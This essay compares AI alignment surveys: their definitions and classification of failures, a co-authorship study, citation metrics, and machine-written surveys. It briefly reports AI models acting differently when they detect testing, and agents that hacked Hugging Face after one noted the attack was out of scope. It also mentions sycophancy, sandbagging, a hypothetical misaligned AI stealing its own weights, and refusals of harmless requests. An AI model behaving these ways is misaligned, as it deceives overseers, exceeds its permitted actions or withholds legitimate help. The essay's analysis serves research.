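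| Anwar and colleagues | Alignment | What a system is trying to do | The developer's intentions | None exactly |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Harm that the AI knowingly causes | The developer's intentions | Takeover avoidance |

Under Anwar and colleagues' definition, a translation program that tries to translate a contract correctly but fails is still aligned, because its aim was right. If alignment is judged by task reliability, the same failure makes the program misaligned.

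Other definitions are broad because they leave a difficult question open. Shen and colleagues concede that theirs is somewhat imprecise, since it doesn't specify what human values are. Shah and colleagues chose a narrow definition that excludes most of the harm that could arise when many AI systems serve many different people. They treat that harm as a structural risk.

### Three cases

Definitions that look similar can classify the same failure differently. The table shows how six schemes would classify three failures: a chatbot that tells a man his hopeless business plan is brilliant, a model that behaves better whenever it detects that someone is testing it, and a model that complies with a request for help breaking into a hospital's computers. Where a survey doesn't discuss a case, the entry is an inference from its categories.

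| Scheme | Flattery | Better behavior under test | Help with a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Model learning, as a poor measure of success | No clear place | No clear place |
| Peking University team | Untruthful output | Deceptive alignment | Malicious use, at the boundary of alignment |
| Shen and colleagues | Dishonesty, probably under outer alignment | Awareness, an anticipated risk | Malicious use, and a failure of harmlessness |
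| Liu and colleagues | Reliability | No clear place | Resistance to misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Proxy gaming, but rarely catastrophic | Deception by a rogue AI | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment if the AI knows the plan is bad, otherwise a mistake | Misalignment | Misuse |

The surveys differ most in how they classify sycophancy. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies it as a new form of hallucination, whereas Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of generative models, put it beside hallucination under truthfulness. The Peking University team uses the word for models that give worse answers to less educated users, although they call this sandbagging in a footnote. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a study of medical questions, treats sycophancy as too much alignment with the user. Sun and colleagues had earlier used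 "over-alignment" for nearly the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests.

The label matters because it suggests a remedy. One standard check for hallucination compares a model's output with its input. If a user writes that his plan can't fail, a flattering answer agrees with the input and may pass the check. Asking the model to think for longer may not help either, since *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* shows that reasoning models can rationalize a user's wrong suggestion. Both *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the preferences used in training reward agreement, which suggests changing how people rate answers.

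Even a good remedy for flattery can cause problems under another ideal. Jha and colleagues point out that a model needs better access to facts to contradict its users, and this access may also make it more aware of its own situation. Companies that decide when their models should override what users believe also gain power over those users.

The schemes built around testing have no category for a model that detects tests. A model can do this without planning to deceive anyone. The Peking University team describes an artificial evolution experiment in which programs came to distinguish testing from training and reproduced more slowly during tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. In both cases, the developer needs evidence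 from outside the tests.

Whether helping with the cyberattack is an alignment failure depends on whom the model is supposed to serve. The Peking University team says that malicious use might not be an alignment failure, but also says, when discussing robustness, that an aligned model ought to refuse harmful requests. These statements are consistent only if "aligned" means aligned with the user in the first and with the developer or the public in the second.

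Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by asking who has the bad intent, because stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI. Checking customers' identities and repairing the hospital's software may stop a hacker, but identity checks won't stop a model that attacks the hospital without being asked. Some cases need both kinds of measures, for example if a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help steal a copy of itself.

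*TrustMH-Bench* counts complying with a harmful request as sycophancy, which combines flattery with misuse. About half of the models tested refused fewer than 50% of direct high-risk requests, and GPT-4o-mini refused only 36%. The label makes some sense in mental health, where the person asking may be the one in danger and a model may comply to please them. It would be a poor fit for the hospital attack, because training a model to flatter less would not necessarily stop it from writing code for a hacker who hasn't asked for its opinion.

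### Who works with whom

Differences in vocabulary last longer when researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers coauthor papers. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics or security of AI.

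One study searched for papers using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, the keywords alone had wrongly accepted 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics, so a language model then read the title and abstract of each matching paper and removed those not mainly about either field. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms and were classed as safety, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and were classed as ethics, and 609 matched both and were classed as mixed.

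Roytburg and Miller labeled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

The 83% figure covers only people who publish on one of the two subjects, and leaves out the 51% of authors in the network who were mixed. The published percentages match exactly if the calculation ignores every link to a mixed author. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics authors had 68.2%. For every 100 links between two safety authors, this implies about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the groups, so the share of links within a group is (100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36), or 83%. That is more separation than chance would produce, since random pairing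 would keep only about half the links within a group.

The evidence that a few people connect the fields is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. In the abstract of their July 2026 conference version, they attribute these connections to 5% of papers, although the result is about authors.

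Within five steps, a path in the network connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 15% of pairs of ethics authors, and 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The labels are also imperfect. "Explainability" was a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so of two papers about explaining a refused loan, one could be labelled safety and the other ethics. The study leaves out journals and preprints, where many of the main surveys appeared, and its language model had instructions to reject surveys that made no new contribution, so it provides little evidence about survey writers themselves. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whom. Jha and colleagues describe the work as a study of citations, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately did not use citations.

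The two teams draw different lessons from the result. Roytburg and Miller want joint conferences and shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Jha and colleagues think it is too early to unify the fields and want conferences to give each kind of alignment its own reviewers. These proposals are partly compatible, because a joint conference could have specialist reviewers. A shared benchmark would be useful if it reported each result separately, because a single score could hide the conflicts that Jha and colleagues describe.

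### Different beliefs or different readers

Surveys might divide the field differently because their authors disagree about the risks, or only because they are written for different readers. Comparing surveys that share an author helps to separate these explanations. Dan Hendrycks led both "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), written for machine-learning researchers, and "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023), written for general readers. Only the later paper makes the AI race a main category. Hendrycks may have become more worried about races by then, but a simpler explanation is that general readers include voters and officials, who can do something about a race that researchers can't do through experiments.

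What authors leave out of a survey shows their beliefs more clearly. Jha and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the scale of the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown". Someone with that opinion would probably omit AI takeover from a survey, whoever its readers were. Jha and colleagues also attribute some of the disagreement to method, because researchers differ over how much speculation is acceptable. This is a difference of degree, since predicting how a chatbot will change society also takes speculation.

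Leaving a subject out of a survey is weak evidence of what its writers believe about that subject. Shah and colleagues left out structural risks for practical reasons, not because they thought them unimportant. A stated reason for an omission is therefore better evidence of belief than a survey's headings. Many surveys give no reason, so it may be impossible to tell what their writers believed.

### Is alignment solvable or sufficient?

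In November 2026, Großmann argued that trying to solve alignment once and for all is misguided. Großmann was criticizing a view held by, among others, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved.

The argument begins with the definition of alignment. If people judge alignment by results, they can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterward. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its action would have seemed aligned at the time but could later seem misaligned if transformers did great harm. Fixing the target in advance avoids this problem but raises others, because people want different things, their wishes change, and AI systems may change those wishes.

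Großmann then argues that nobody can guarantee alignment even with a fixed target. Ordinary neural networks are hard enough to verify, and for systems that can run any program, no verification method works in every case. Even a model that fails only once in a million requests will fail about 1,000 times a day if it answers a billion requests a day.

Last, aligned systems could still do harm together or through their effects on society. In predictive policing, for example, a program sends more officers to a district, they record more crime there, and the program responds by sending still more. The hospital attack could also happen without any forbidden answer. Hackers who don't know the hospital's software might ask a model to explain its design, interpret some logs and adapt existing code, and the answers together might make the attack possible.

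The claim about definitions is strongest against broad targets such as "human values", but narrower targets can work. Großmann describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR classified the incident as misalignment. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because others were doing it. People could see that this was wrong without a theory of human values and without waiting for the consequences.

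The mathematical results rule out a method that works for every system, but developers may still be able to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, which is all safety engineers have ever required. Großmann accepts that many uses do not need perfect behavior, but replies that small failure rates can still be dangerous at scale. How dangerous they are depends on the type of failure, since a thousand flattering answers a day may be tolerable but a thousand answers that help people build biological weapons would not be.

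Few survey writers would dispute that alignment alone is not enough. Shah and colleagues and the Peking University team already treat governance as necessary, and Großmann even prefers McKinlay and colleagues' definition, which makes alignment a continuing process. The critique is therefore a good objection to anyone who plans to relax once alignment is solved, but a weaker objection to most survey writers.

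Großmann recommends spending more on monitoring AI's effects and making institutions resilient, while still treating alignment as an important way to control risk. Resilience faces the same three objections as alignment: people disagree about what a resilient society looks like, nobody can guarantee one, and preparing a single hospital does not prepare a whole country. These objections are poor reasons to neglect either resilience or alignment.

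## What citation counts show about the surveys' influence

A citation count is the number of later works in an index that list a given work among their references. Citations give some idea of who reads whom. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, so the count is an imperfect measure of influence, though many people treat it as one. For instance, Srinivasan and colleagues cite Anwar and colleagues but probably did not get their question from them.

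In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made more use of the survey by Everitt and colleagues. They meant their own statistics to supplement it as the general survey, and they drew on it for advice about future research, such as work on overriding an agent's dangerous actions. Each of these papers still adds only one to the citation count of the work it cites.

A survey can have influence without being cited. If a hospital's lawyer copies a list of tests from a survey into a contract with a chatbot supplier, the survey has changed what the supplier does, but its citation count stays the same. Citation counts also don't measure quality. A survey with a serious error may be cited by everyone who corrects it, and an excellent survey of a subject that few people study may hardly be cited.

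### Why indexes disagree

In June 2026 Crossref, which registers publications and records links between them, listed 26 citations of the journal version of *AI Alignment*. Counts for the preprint run into the hundreds. These figures don't conflict, because the two versions have separate records. The preprint's permanent identifier comes from DataCite, another registration body, so a citation of the preprint does not necessarily add to the journal version's count at Crossref. The journal version also has a new title, and only the preprint was available to cite in the survey's first two years.

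An index can merge the records for the survey's preprint and journal version, but adding their citation counts would double-count any paper that cites both. If six papers cite only the preprint, three cite only the journal version and one cites both, the counts are seven and four. These add up to 11, although only ten papers cite the survey. The Chinese paper by Ji and colleagues should keep its own record because it is a separate text, even though it covers many of the same topics.

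Indexes also cover different publications. Juric and colleagues compared three of them in January 2020. Google Scholar had the most material, including important preprints, but the quality varied and the results were hard to explore. Web of Science had particularly little on AI safety. Juric and colleagues considered Scopus the best compromise. Nearly 48% of the documents they identified were conference papers, so an index that left out conferences would miss about half of this literature. They also say that much interesting work appears only in preprints, blog posts or blog comments. Even a long blog post about a survey may not add to the survey's citation count.

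CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reduces these gaps by merging several sources, including Web of Science, arXiv and a large Chinese database. It then uses citations to sort papers into clusters whose members cite one another heavily. This assumes only that papers on related subjects tend to cite each other, which is safer than assuming that the most cited paper is the best.

The date of a count also matters, because most totals only grow. OpenAlex, another index, gives each work's citations by year as well as in total. But the yearly figures cover only the last ten years, so in 2026 they omit the first two years of citations to Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2014 article.

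Even accurate counts can produce a misleading ranking if the list omits papers. In 2020 the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* listed papers on the safety of transformative AI with their citations. A reader objected that it favored large organizations. The database included a paper Dan Hendrycks had written with co-authors from DeepMind, but omitted another he had led in the same year without them. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin.

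### Citations per month

A fair ranking of the alignment surveys would need citation counts for all of them from the same index on the same day. The Crossref figure covers only one survey, so it can't support a ranking, but it can show how much a ranking would depend on the method.

The simplest way to correct for age is to divide a survey's citation count by the months since it first appeared. *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted the journal version of *AI Alignment* in September 2025, so its 26 citations by June 2026 come to about 2.9 a month. Dividing the same 26 by the 32 months since the preprint appeared gives only 0.8 a month, but this mixes the journal version's citations with the preprint's age. If the preprint had 100 citations, its rate would be 3.1 a month, and if it had 900, the rate would be 28. A ranking could therefore put the same survey near the top or bottom, depending on which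 version's record the compiler used.

The table uses an invented figure of 500 citations for each work in June 2026 to show how age alone would affect a comparison.

| Work | First posted or published | Months to June 2026 | Monthly rate if it had 500 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, journal version | December 2014 | 138 | 3.6 |
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | 120 | 4.2 |
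| Everitt and colleagues | May 2018 | 97 | 5.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2023 | 34 | 14.7 |
| *AI Alignment*, preprint | October 2023 | 32 | 15.6 |
| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | 26 | 19.2 |

A monthly average doesn't fully remove the effect of age, because citations don't arrive at a steady rate. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021), a study of 5.9 million journal articles, found that an article's chances of being cited tend to peak in about the fifth year after publication. If surveys of AI follow the same pattern, the three newest works in the table have not reached their peak, while the average for the oldest includes many years after it. But AI research moves faster than most subjects, so the peak may come sooner.

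Length probably also matters, since a survey that covers 40 topics gives researchers in 40 areas a reason to cite it. McMahan and McFarland's results suggest that the number of references matters more than the number of pages. Articles with longer reference lists received more citations, but among articles with reference lists of similar length, those with more pages received slightly fewer. Their figures are mostly for ordinary articles, so they are only a rough guide to surveys. A survey may also have a long reference list simply because it covers a large field with many potential readers.

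A survey's audience also affects its citation count. *AI Alignment* was meant for AI researchers, who publish papers and need sources to cite in their introductions. A graduate student may cite the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues after only skimming the abstract, but a member of parliament who changes her vote after reading it does not add to its count.

### How many papers there are to do the citing

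A recent survey also has more papers that could cite it than an older one had at the same age. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles released from 2018 to 2023, which a machine-learning model identified in a very large collection of research. The annual number grew by 312%, to roughly four times its 2018 level, so ten citations from articles released in 2023 represent about the same share of the field as two or three from articles released in 2018.

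The journal version of *AI Alignment* had 26 citations after nine months, equivalent to about 35 a year. That is far from small, since the median article in McMahan and McFarland's sample received 0.85 a year. But their sample ends in 2016 and covers many sciences, so it doesn't show how the survey compares with others on AI. By ETO's count, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The 28 doesn't establish that the survey was below average for its field, because it comes from a different index and includes articles that had been collecting citations for years.

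ETO's earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with an average of 33 citations each. The later average may be lower because the field was growing quickly and a larger share of its articles were new. The fall in the share of articles with American authors, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. These percentages imply about 12,000 such articles in the first edition and 13,500 in the second, an increase of only 1,500 while the total grew by 15,000. Since the two periods share five years, the composition of the field is unlikely to have changed that much. Missing information about authors' countries or changes in the data could explain some of the fall. ETO describes all of its figures as estimates, and its very broad definition of AI safety includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning.

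Juric and colleagues covered an earlier period, 1985 to 2019. They searched for 11 topics, ranging from AI ethics to reward hacking, and found that research had increased significantly since 2015. Interpretability contributed the most to this growth, while AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, which limits the number of irrelevant papers but does not show how many relevant ones the searches missed.

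The study's list of common techniques suggests that it covers a different field from the one most alignment surveys describe. It includes 1,017 papers on decision trees, 929 on fuzzy systems and 738 on genetic algorithms, all older methods than the large neural networks behind language models. Many of these papers were probably about making such systems easier to explain, and their authors would have had little reason to cite a survey of AGI safety. Growth in the field as the study defines it therefore doesn't necessarily mean that every survey has a growing audience.

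Surveys were already common. Juric and colleagues list 45, although they use "survey" loosely enough to include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Only eight of the 45 covered AI safety in general, compared with nine on AI ethics and eight on interpretability. Reviews made up just under 4% of the documents their searches found.

### Whether surveys take citations from other papers

Some of a survey's citations might have gone to other papers if nobody had written it. Someone who wants to mention goal misgeneralization, for example, could cite four experiments or one survey that describes them. If 100 researchers would have cited all four experiments but half of them cite only the survey, the survey gains 50 citations and the experiments lose a total of 200.

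McMahan and McFarland tested whether this happens in science generally. They counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize a subject, as reviews. For a sample of about 144,000 articles, they modeled how many citations each received per year and whether that number changed after a review cited it. They controlled for the rise and decline in each article's citations over time, its journal's standing, and how often other papers cited it together with reviewed work. This last control helps separate a review's effect from reviewers' tendency to choose certain kinds of article.

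After one review cited an article, the article's expected citations were about 11% lower in every later year. After three reviews, they were about 30% lower (0.89³ ≈ 0.70). These are the model's baseline estimates, and the effect varied greatly between articles. The median reviewed article lost nearly 40% of its expected citations for each review that cited it. About 30% of reviewed articles gained at least slightly, and about 12% of those, or less than 4% of all reviewed articles, more than doubled their citations.

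The articles that gained citations after a review tended to connect separate groups of research within a subject, and they became the standard works to cite. McMahan and McFarland compare a review to a subway map, which shows the main stations and the lines between them but leaves out most of the streets. The subject as a whole received more attention, even though most individual papers received less.

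A good survey of AI alignment may help newcomers find the field while making them less likely to read the original experiments. This can cause errors, because a survey may reduce an experiment on one small model to a sentence about language models in general. A researcher who cites only the survey may then repeat the general claim.

The effect may not be the same size in this field. The study's data end in 2016 and leave out conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. The loss was also smaller in medicine and the social sciences than elsewhere, so it evidently depends on a field's habits. An Annual Reviews article has more authority than a preprint from a little-known team, and readers may be less willing to treat the preprint as a substitute for the original research. On the other hand, there are many more alignment surveys than invited reviews,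 and in the study each additional review reduced an article's citations further.

Software that helps researchers find papers could change these habits. *Making AI citations count with Asta*, from the research institute Ai2, describes the worry that such tools will keep recommending famous papers, whose fame already tends to attract more citations. Ai2 compared the works its Asta tool cited from March to September 2025 with those human authors cited, and found that Asta spread its citations more evenly. The comparison covered only papers whose full text Asta could search, which received 85% of its citations. Machine-written surveys may affect citation counts quite differently.

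### Use beyond citation

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a collection of schemes for classifying risks from AI, includes every category from Liu and colleagues' survey. A company listing its own risks could take "miscalibration" from the repository without opening the survey. The scheme's inclusion is good evidence that it is available to people outside research, but doesn't show how many of them use it.

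Policy documents provide somewhat stronger evidence of influence than citation counts. The first Singapore Consensus brought the challenge paper by Anwar and colleagues to officials who could affect research funding, although it is hard to tell which of the Consensus's priorities would have been different without the paper. Citations are an even poorer measure of the International AI Safety Report's influence, because the report is meant mainly for governments.

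Surveys are also useful for teaching, as DAIR.AI's page on the survey by Wang and colleagues shows. The LessWrong reader who called *AI Alignment* a grab bag particularly praised its short explanations of debate and other kinds of scalable oversight. One comment is weak evidence, but it is more direct evidence that someone learned from the survey than a citation in a list of 200 references.

Distinctive vocabulary can be even more informative. The words "robustness" and "fairness" could have come from dozens of documents, so a regulator who uses them may never have seen a survey of trustworthiness. "Forward alignment" and "backward alignment" are much less common, so other safety researchers who sort techniques under those headings very probably took the division from the Peking University survey, either directly or through someone who had read it.

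## Mass-produced surveys and surveys written by language models

A language model can draft a survey in minutes, so people can now produce surveys of fields they have never worked in. These surveys compete for readers with ones that specialists spent months writing. Since reviews tend to draw citations away from the papers they cover, the new surveys may also affect which experiments people hear about. Lin and colleagues compare mass-produced surveys to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk requests overload a website until real visitors can't use it.

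### The growth in surveys since 2020

Lin and colleagues counted 10,063 computer science surveys posted to arXiv from 2020 to 2024, identifying them by words in their titles. The number rose every year, and rose faster from around 2022 or 2023, when ChatGPT and its competitors came into use.

They also ran an AI-text detector on the papers. Its average score rose after 2022, and two other detectors showed a similar acceleration. However, one of those two had already shown a 23% rise from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of what these detectors measure must have another cause.

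Another sign was that some people posted many surveys. Lin and colleagues called an author abnormal if they submitted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. The number of such authors rose every year. Someone who posts surveys of robotics, medical imaging, fraud detection and machine translation alone in one month has very probably used a language model. But the rule would also flag a professor who turned four old lecture courses into surveys, and it would miss a team of five who generated ten. Working alone has also become more common. The share of arXiv papers with one author rose from 11% in the third quarter of 2025 to 17% a year later, according to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026).

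Finally, Lin and colleagues compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic. On average, any two shared about 60% to 70% of their references. A percentage like this can be ambiguous when the lists differ in length. If a survey with 50 references has 40 in common with a survey that has 200, the overlap is 80% of one list and 20% of the other. Jaccard similarity avoids the problem by dividing the number of shared references by the number of different references in the two lists together:

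J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In this example J is 40/210, or 0.19. Two surveys that each cite 100 works and share 65 have a J of 65/135, or 0.48. For surveys on similar topics, Lin and colleagues found values below 0.3 before 2022 and above 0.5 afterward.

They accept that overlap does not prove machine authorship. Surveys of a very new subject have to cite the same few papers, whoever writes them. For example, they found more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, within about a month, and even careful writers could hardly have avoided citing much the same work. The comparison over time also uses only several papers a year, so it would be more convincing with a larger sample of equally narrow and new topics.

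### What a detector score can prove

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 surveys, of which language models wrote 100. Its detector flags 90% of the machine-written surveys and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That makes 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so people wrote half of the flagged surveys. If models had written only 20 of the surveys, the same detector would flag 18 of those and 98 of the others, and about 84% of its flags would be false. The proportion of false flags therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted surveys that models wrote, which the journal doesn't know.

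False alarms may be especially common for surveys. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested two detection methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT. One method estimates the share of machine-written papers in a group from the adjectives they contain. It put that share at 13.1% for reviews but only 1.9% for other papers, so it evidently misclassified the ordinary prose of some reviews as machine-written. The other method, a commercial detector called Pangram, produced no false positives in the sample.

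Elazar and Antoniak corrected the first method's results with a formula from medical testing:

corrected share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A measured share of 30% among reviews, for instance, becomes (0.30 − 0.131)/0.869, or about 19%. After correction, the estimated share for computer science reviews rose from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025. For other papers, it rose from 6.2% to 18.9%. Pangram's 2025 estimates were 43.3% for reviews and 23.3% for other papers. The methods show a rising share that is higher for reviews, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

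Most of these figures come from titles and abstracts alone. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 65 reviews with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 33. People may have written the other 32 themselves and asked a model only for the abstract. Detectors also can't distinguish someone who generated a whole survey from someone who wrote it in Korean and had a model improve the English. Detector scores are therefore reasonable evidence of a trend across thousands of papers, but poor evidence against any one author.

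### arXiv's rule of October 2025

On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider reviews and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was enforcing an existing policy, under which moderators had sometimes accepted reviews of academic interest from known researchers. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, that language models had made them easy to produce, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule was meant to free its volunteer moderators for other papers.

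Elazar and Antoniak object that the rule is aimed at the wrong papers. Reviews and position papers made up only about 8% of computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, and they estimate that machine-written papers of other kinds outnumbered machine-written reviews and position papers by nearly six to one. This is a good objection if arXiv wants less machine-written text, but a weaker one if it wants moderators to spend less time on the papers it considers least valuable. The estimates cover only papers that arXiv posted. arXiv did not release data on submissions, so outsiders can't tell how many reviews the moderators were already reading and rejecting.

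The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. By Elazar and Antoniak's count, reviews and position papers make up 49% of arXiv's Computers and Society category but 2% of computer vision. Researchers who study how AI affects schools, for example, often contribute by bringing together scattered evidence, while computer vision researchers usually report a new method.

A less obvious objection comes from *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), an economic model of science in which an AI summarizes the literature by following the majority of papers. Suppose the AI is wrong about something and a share s of papers simply repeat its answer. The rest come from careful researchers, who are right with probability q. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI, but accept papers that disagree with it only with probability r. The summary is then correct only if

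s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

If careful researchers are right 90% of the time and nobody filters the papers (r = 1), the summary stays correct until about 44% of papers repeat the AI. If reviewers reject half of the papers that disagree with the AI, the limit falls to 26%. *AI-Augmented Research* therefore criticizes arXiv for adopting the journals' filter, which it hadn't used before. The argument is worrying for original research, but arXiv's rule doesn't cover that, so an experiment that contradicts the AI can still appear there without peer review.

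The biologist's complaint that preprints exist to avoid delay applies more directly.

That biologist, Prachee Avasthi (2026), argues that advocates of open science are accidentally creating journals by adding filters whenever AI makes them nervous. Waiting for a journal can cause a long delay. The Peking University team's alignment survey appeared as a preprint almost two years before a journal accepted it, and arXiv would probably have rejected the preprint under its present rule. Authors can still post such surveys elsewhere, such as in the Stanford Digital Repository, which has invited Stanford authors to deposit those that arXiv no longer takes, but readers then have to search many archives instead of one.

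There is still little evidence of what the rule has achieved. Elazar and Antoniak's figures are projections from earlier papers, and they don't show how many surveys the rule has kept out. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions of all kinds in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Most of these submissions were probably not reviews, so the total doesn't show whether the rule reduced the number of reviews, but the rule did not solve the moderators' wider problem of growing submissions.

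On October 1, 2026, arXiv therefore began limiting everyone to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is only about 1% more per day than in September, but one month is too short to show whether growth has slowed. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, so two people working together can still post four surveys in a month.

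### How a program writes a survey

In *AutoSurvey*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first system to use language-model agents to write long academic surveys. A user enters a topic, and the program searches 530,000 computer science papers from arXiv for the 1,200 most relevant. It divides their abstracts into batches, and a language model drafts an outline from each batch. The model then merges the drafts into one outline with eight sections and a short description of each subsection.

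Next, the program searches again for each subsection, gives the model 60 papers and has it write the text with citations. It drafts the subsections in parallel, which saves a lot of time. The model then revises each one with the neighboring subsections in view, removes repetition and checks the citations against the papers. The program runs the whole process twice, and a group of models picks the better survey. Wang and colleagues put the cost at $1.20 per survey.

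Some of these shortcuts affect what the survey can contain. When writing a subsection, the model is given at most the first 1,500 tokens (roughly 1,100 words) of each paper. These usually cover the introduction, where researchers explain what they achieved, but not the limitations at the end. The subsections are also drafted in parallel, each without access to the others, so the model may recommend a method in one subsection and report in another that it fails in large models.

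Later systems changed different parts of the process. SurveyForge (2025) bases its outlines on how human-written surveys are organized. SurveyX (2025) collects and organizes its material in a separate phase before writing. AutoSurvey2 keeps the parallel drafting and repeated revision, and adds a live search for recent papers.

The systems produce very different documents. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark that covers several academic disciplines, compares their output with human-written surveys. In the table, 1.00 means the same amount as in the human-written surveys.

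| System | Words | References | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| SurveyForge | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| SurveyX | 2.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| AutoSurvey2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

AutoSurvey used four times as many words as people did to cover about the same number of references. The near absence of tables is a bad sign, because survey writers often use tables to compare methods side by side. SurveyX did best on tables and images but cited less than a quarter as many works as people did.

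### Citation recall and precision

A survey can cite real papers that don't support its claims. Wang and colleagues measure this with citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. Precision is the share of citations that help to support a claim. A citation counts toward precision if all the sources cited for the claim together support the claim, and if that source either supports the claim alone or is needed for the others to support it.

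Suppose a short survey of flattery in chatbots makes four claims.

| Claim | Sources | Is the claim supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots often agree with users' mistakes | A, which found this | Yes | A |
| People give flattering answers higher ratings | B, which found this, and C, which is about translation | Yes, by B | B |
| The problem occurs in English and Chinese | D, which tested English, and E, which tested Chinese | Yes, by D and E together | D and E |
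| Longer reasoning cures the problem | F, which tested one small model on one task | No | None |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, because the sources support three of the four claims. Precision is 4/6, or 67%, because four of the six citations count.

At the greatest length tested, AutoSurvey's recall was 82% and its precision 77%, compared with 86% and 78% for human-written surveys. Without its search for papers, recall fell to 60% and precision to 52%, so much of the accuracy depends on giving the model real sources. A language model judged whether each source supported its claim, and it may have missed support that a specialist would see, so the 86% recall for human-written surveys doesn't necessarily mean that one claim in seven was wrong.

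Wang and colleagues also examined 100 unsupported claims by hand. Of these, 51 generalized a finding beyond what the source showed, as with source F in the example, 39 cited a source that was irrelevant or did not match the claim, and 10 rested on a misreading of the source. Overgeneralization is particularly harmful in a survey because the source is about the right subject, so a reader who only glances at its title won't notice the error. Neither measure detects omissions, so a survey that left out every critic of a method could still score 100% on both.

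### Benchmarks with models as judges

*SurveyEval* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven survey-writing systems on 38 topics, 20 of them in computer science. A language model scored each survey from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as coverage and critical analysis, using a human-written survey of the same topic for comparison. In computer science, the best system, ScienceOne, averaged 4.14, and SurveyX averaged 2.77. Originality was the weakest quality for six of the seven systems in that field, and even ScienceOne scored only 3.05 for it. The paper's first author belongs to the institute that produced ScienceOne, so an independent test would be useful.

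Zhao and colleagues also use the terms recall and precision, but to measure how closely a survey's reference list matches that of a human-written survey. If the human survey cites 100 works, the machine's cites 80, and 60 appear in both, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. ScienceOne scored 91% and 84%, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.77. Lin and colleagues would treat that much overlap between two surveys as suspicious.

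The overlap may have occurred because the systems found the human survey and used its references. They received its exact title and could search the web, and Zhao and colleagues don't mention any step to prevent this. Wang and colleagues did remove the human surveys from AutoSurvey's database before testing it.

*DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) scores surface quality and academic value separately. Most generated surveys scored above 4 for content and outline, but their scores for academic value were generally below 4. Human-written surveys, which served as the upper limit, scored about 4.8. A generated survey can therefore look nearly as good as a human-written one or clearly worse, depending on the criteria.

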